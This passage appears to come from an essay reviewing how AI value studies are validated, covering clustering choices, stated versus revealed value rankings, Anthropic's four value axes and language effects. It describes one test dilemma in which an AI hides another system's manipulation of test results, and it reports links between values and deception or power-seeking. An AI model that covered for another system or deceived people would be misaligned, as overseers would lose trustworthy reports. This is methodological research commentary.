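The researchers also chose their method using values they later used to test it. They tried five ways of representing the 66 values and three clustering algorithms, then kept the combination that formed the clearest groups. They didn't use the training effects to make this choice, which limits the problem, but values from another developer's rules would be a cleaner test. The selection step also shows that internal measures can overstate how good the groups are. When the researchers judged activation-based groups by the same distances that had produced them, the adjusted silhouette averaged 25.5, about ten times ValueMap's score on training effects.

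The similarities between values are fairly stable across models. They correlated at 0.84 on average across the eight combinations of model and training method, which Liu and colleagues take as initial evidence that models share a "value space". The categories are much less stable. The researchers built ValueMap from the 266 Anthropic categories with a large Olmo model and again with a smaller Qwen model. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.82, but the adjusted Rand index between the resulting groupings was only 0.24. Between the Olmo version and Anthropic's own categories, the index was 0.10. Both findings make sense if values are spread continuously, with no clear gaps between groups, because a small shift can then move many of them across a boundary. Developers who want to predict spillover may therefore do better using the similarities directly than relying on four categories.

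Even a taxonomy that predicted training effects perfectly wouldn't suit every purpose. The 66 values include substantive medical guidance and substantive legal help. If training on either one improves both, a taxonomy of training effects should combine them, but a hospital auditing an assistant's medical advice needs them to be separate. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar difficulty with "aggressiveness". If one person uses the word for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility, evidence that a test measures aggressiveness can convince one and not the other.

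### What models choose and what they say they value

LitmusValues, the system in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, ranks its value classes by the choices that models make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded 1,040 short questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 detailed dilemmas, and the researchers kept 3,000 at random. In one, an AI system can hide another system's manipulation of test results to protect promising medical trials. When a model chooses an action, the researchers count a win for the values that Claude associated with that action over those it associated with the alternative. They convert these wins into Elo ratings, as in chess.

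They also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using 1,200 questions. The stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers and first in their choices. With 16 classes, a correlation has to reach about ±0.5 to be distinguishable from zero, so these negative values don't show that the models do the opposite of what they say. But the models' statements were a poor guide to their choices in these dilemmas.

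The revealed ranking also has weaknesses. If Claude tended to put privacy on the side that any cautious system would choose, privacy would often win even if the models gave it no special weight. A ranking based on two fixed options may also not describe how a model behaves in conversation. According to *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026), models shift from protective values such as harmlessness towards personal ones such as user autonomy when they answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

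The researchers then measured how the values were associated with risky behaviour. Actions that expressed truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely to involve power-seeking as actions that didn't, while for creativity the ratio was 2.89. Actions that expressed care were more likely to involve privacy violations (1.98) and deception (1.69). But Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels. A coder that has labelled an action "truthfulness" is unlikely to label it "deception" as well, so some of these links may follow from the meanings of the labels.

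HarmBench, a public test, is a more independent criterion because it measures whether models help with things like cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation, none of which appear in the dilemmas. Among 28 models with published scores, the safer ones gave higher priority to privacy (a correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40), and lower priority to care (−0.48), learning (−0.49) and sustainability (−0.55).

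These are the six significant results among 16 classes. After a strict correction for 16 tests, a correlation among 28 models would have to reach about 0.54 to be significant, and only sustainability does. The six results also aren't independent, because Elo ratings are relative and one value's rating can rise only if others fall. Some of the 28 models are different sizes of the same model, so they provide less evidence than 28 unrelated models would.

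Sustainability is also the hardest of the six to explain, since it isn't obvious why a model that favours it would be more willing to help a hacker. For other values, the researchers suggest that caring can involve white lies, and that exploratory values such as learning can lead a model past its safety training. Both ideas are plausible, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that "rationalization is not construct validation". The researchers could turn these ideas into real evidence by predicting the direction of the effect for each class before testing newer models.

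The classes may also be too broad. On average across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher and truthfulness 3.8 places lower when the outcome affected people than when it affected other AI systems. A single overall rank for truthfulness hides that difference, which could matter to someone using the ranking to find AI systems that would deceive people.

### Four axes and people's impressions

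Anthropic has compared its four value axes with what people say about its models. The axes are deference versus caution, warmth versus rigor, depth versus brevity, and candor versus execution. They are based on conversations split equally across three Claude models and 20 languages.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture 15% of the variation that remains after controlling for task, topic and the user's values. If the study's 339 values were unrelated and equally variable, four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the values do form patterns, though the axes leave most of the variation unexplained. The Decoder also reports that only the first two axes pair real opposites. Depth and brevity can appear in the same conversation, as can candor and execution.

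The differences between models are small. The largest gap in Anthropic's figures is on the first axis, where Sonnet 4.6 leans towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations and Opus 4.7 leans towards caution by 0.24. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

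Anthropic points out that these profiles match what people say about the models. Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, staff associate it with transparency, honesty and humility, and the company described Sonnet 4.6 as warm in its launch post. The researchers take this as a sign that their method tracks something real. The match is weak confirmation, though it would have been worrying if the axes had contradicted all of these impressions. Some of the impressions come from the company that trained the models and ran the study, and Anthropic doesn't describe collecting them before the results were known or from people who couldn't tell which model they were using. The Decoder also notes that this isn't an independent check.

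The match with staff impressions is also weaker than it sounds. Staff associate Opus 4.6 with brevity, but Sonnet 4.6 leans further towards brevity (0.14 against 0.08). Opus 4.7 is known for rigor, and Anthropic's text says it leans furthest that way. But each model supplied a third of the conversations, so their average positions should roughly cancel out. Sonnet 4.6 is at 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 is at 0.10 towards rigor, so Opus 4.7 should be only about 0.07 towards rigor, less than Opus 4.6. These impressions are so informal that people can count either result as a match.

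A more convincing test would have people rate conversations for caution without knowing which model wrote the replies. If the models' ratings also differed by 0.38 standard deviations, about 110 conversations per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Another useful test, which Anthropic suggests, is to change a model's character training or instructions and see whether its profile moves as expected. Cronbach and Meehl recommend such interventions for traits that are hard to assess in any other way. Someone other than Claude would still need to check the change, since Claude could recognise the intended style and label it accordingly.

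### Differences between languages

Anthropic found the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic replies and the most rigor in English and Russian ones. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is. But Sonnet 4.6 labelled the values in every language and may not have applied the same standard in each. If it labels ordinary Hindi courtesies as personal warmth, Hindi replies will score higher on warmth even when their advice is identical. Controlling for the user's values doesn't solve this, because Claude labelled those too.

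Anthropic looked for this bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. Translation should preserve a conversation's content, so a change in its labels suggests a problem with the coder. The Decoder reports that Anthropic couldn't rule out remaining bias. Translation can add or remove politeness, and translated Hindi may lack the phrases that affect the labels in conversations originally written in Hindi.

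Two other studies, neither of which needs a model to interpret free text, suggest that the coder isn't responsible for every difference between languages. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* tested more than 30 models on survey questions that people had translated into eight European languages. Some answers depended on the language, but models agreed completely on other questions. *Do Frontier LLMs Still Express Different Values in Different Languages?* asked models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to rate from 0 to 100 how important and how positive various topics are for society. These ratings also varied with the language of the prompt.

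Neither study measures how warmly a model gives advice. People fluent in both Hindi and Russian could measure this by rating the warmth of Claude's replies to the same business plan in each language. If they saw a much smaller difference than Sonnet's labels show, the rest of the difference would probably come from the labelling.
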